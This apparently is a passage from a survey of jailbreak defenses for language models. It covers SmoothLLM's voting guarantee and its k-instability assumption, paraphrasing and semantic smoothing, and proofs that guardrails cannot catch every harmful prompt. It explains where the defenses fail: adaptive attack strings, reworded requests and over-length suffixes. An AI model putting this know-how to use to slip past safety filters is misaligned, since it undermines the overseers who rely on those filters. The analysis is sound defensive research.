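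*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also tests many altered versions of a prompt, but alters them at random. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and collects the language model's responses. It then judges whether each response is objectionable, takes a majority vote, and returns a response that agrees with the majority.

This resembles voting under Gaussian noise, but the guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. An attack string is *k-unstable* if it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change, and keeps working otherwise. Let α now be the probability that the random changes to one copy stop the attack. The vote then stops the attack with probability

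the sum, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, of C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies.

Suppose the last 100 characters of a 240-character prompt are an 8-unstable attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. At least 8 of these changes fall within the string with probability 0.86, so α is about 0.86. With 10 copies, the vote stops the attack about 99.9% of the time.

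The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to 8-unstable strings. If a string still works in 70% of the altered copies, the same vote stops it only 15% of the time. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption. To support it, they report that changing 10% of the characters in strings from one automated attack reduced the success rate to below 1%. That is good evidence about those strings, but an attacker who knows the defense can look for strings that still work after more changes.

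Nobody has proved the assumption for any particular language model. A proof would have to cover every way of changing k or more characters of every string an attacker might use. The overlap argument behind Gaussian smoothing doesn't help either, because it needs the altered copies of the attacked prompt to overlap with those of the same request followed by a harmless string. If the two strings differ in all 100 positions, 24 changes to each can't make them equal, so the two sets of copies never overlap and their distributions give no bound on how differently the model responds.

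Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it didn't hold. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate didn't drop to zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack works with probability at most ε after k or more characters change. In the example above, with ε = 0.05, α falls from 0.86 but stays at or above 0.82, and the vote still stops the attack at least 99.6% of the time.

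This is more realistic, but ε has to be estimated from measurements. In one example, they fit a curve to the measured success rates and conclude that ε = 0.05 is justified for six or more changed characters. They acknowledge that the curve may not carry over to other attacks or models. Their analysis also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the altered copies. The result predicts what happens under attacks like those they measured, whereas erase-and-check's guarantee covers every string up to length d. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates SmoothLLM's guarantee and proof, still under the original assumption.

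### Paraphrasing

Another defense has a language model reword the prompt before the main model answers it. The rewording is meant to keep the meaning of the request while destroying an attack string that depends on exact characters. Kumar and colleagues class paraphrasing as an empirical defense without a performance guarantee. Erasing the right number of tokens from P + α returns exactly P, but no one has a bound on what a paraphrasing model might produce from P + α, because it receives the attacker's text too.

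*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines a vote with several transformations meant to preserve meaning. It reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than other defenses in tests on three language models and three attacks. The results are useful evidence about those three attacks, but they don't provide the missing bound.

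A defender using erase-and-check could still paraphrase each erased version before passing it to the filter. The paraphrasing model and the filter then act as one filter, and the proof applies to the pair. The certified rate would be the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the pair flags.

### The NIST argument about guardrails

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicized a mathematical proof about the limits of AI security, which it describes as an extension of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems (NIST, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. This seems to contradict a certificate for a safety filter.

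Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the institute, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He considers a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, the statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true for infinitely many x.

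A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs and output the first x for which the checker accepts this statement. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. If it output an x, the statement about that x would be false. The checker therefore never accepts the statement, even for an x where it is true.

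Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy goes further than the proof, which concerns a fact about program length that the checker can't verify. A filter can block a prompt without verifying that fact. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt lets no harmful ones through. Vassilev also states a theorem for prompts of limited length, but there are finitely many of these, so a complete list of the harmful ones would work as a filter in principle, though it would be too large for any computer to store.

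*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides whether a computer may run a given program. To be useful, the guardrail must allow safe programs as well as block dangerous ones, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do both without error. It also proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

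Both results are consistent with erase-and-check's theorem, which covers only prompts of the form P + α, where the filter flags P and α has at most d tokens. A harmful prompt can get through if the attacker rewords the request so that the filter no longer flags it, or adds 21 tokens when d is 20. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the harmful test prompts without any attack, so the certificate doesn't cover those either. PatchCleanser's guarantee is similarly limited to one patch of a stated size on images that pass the 666 checks.

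Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for prompts that get through, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security quotes him as aiming to reach a state in which finding new exploits takes more resources than attackers have. Erase-and-check fits this approach because its proof holds for any filter. After an update, the defender only has to run the new filter on unaltered harmful prompts to get the new certified rate, and on safe prompts to measure false alarms.
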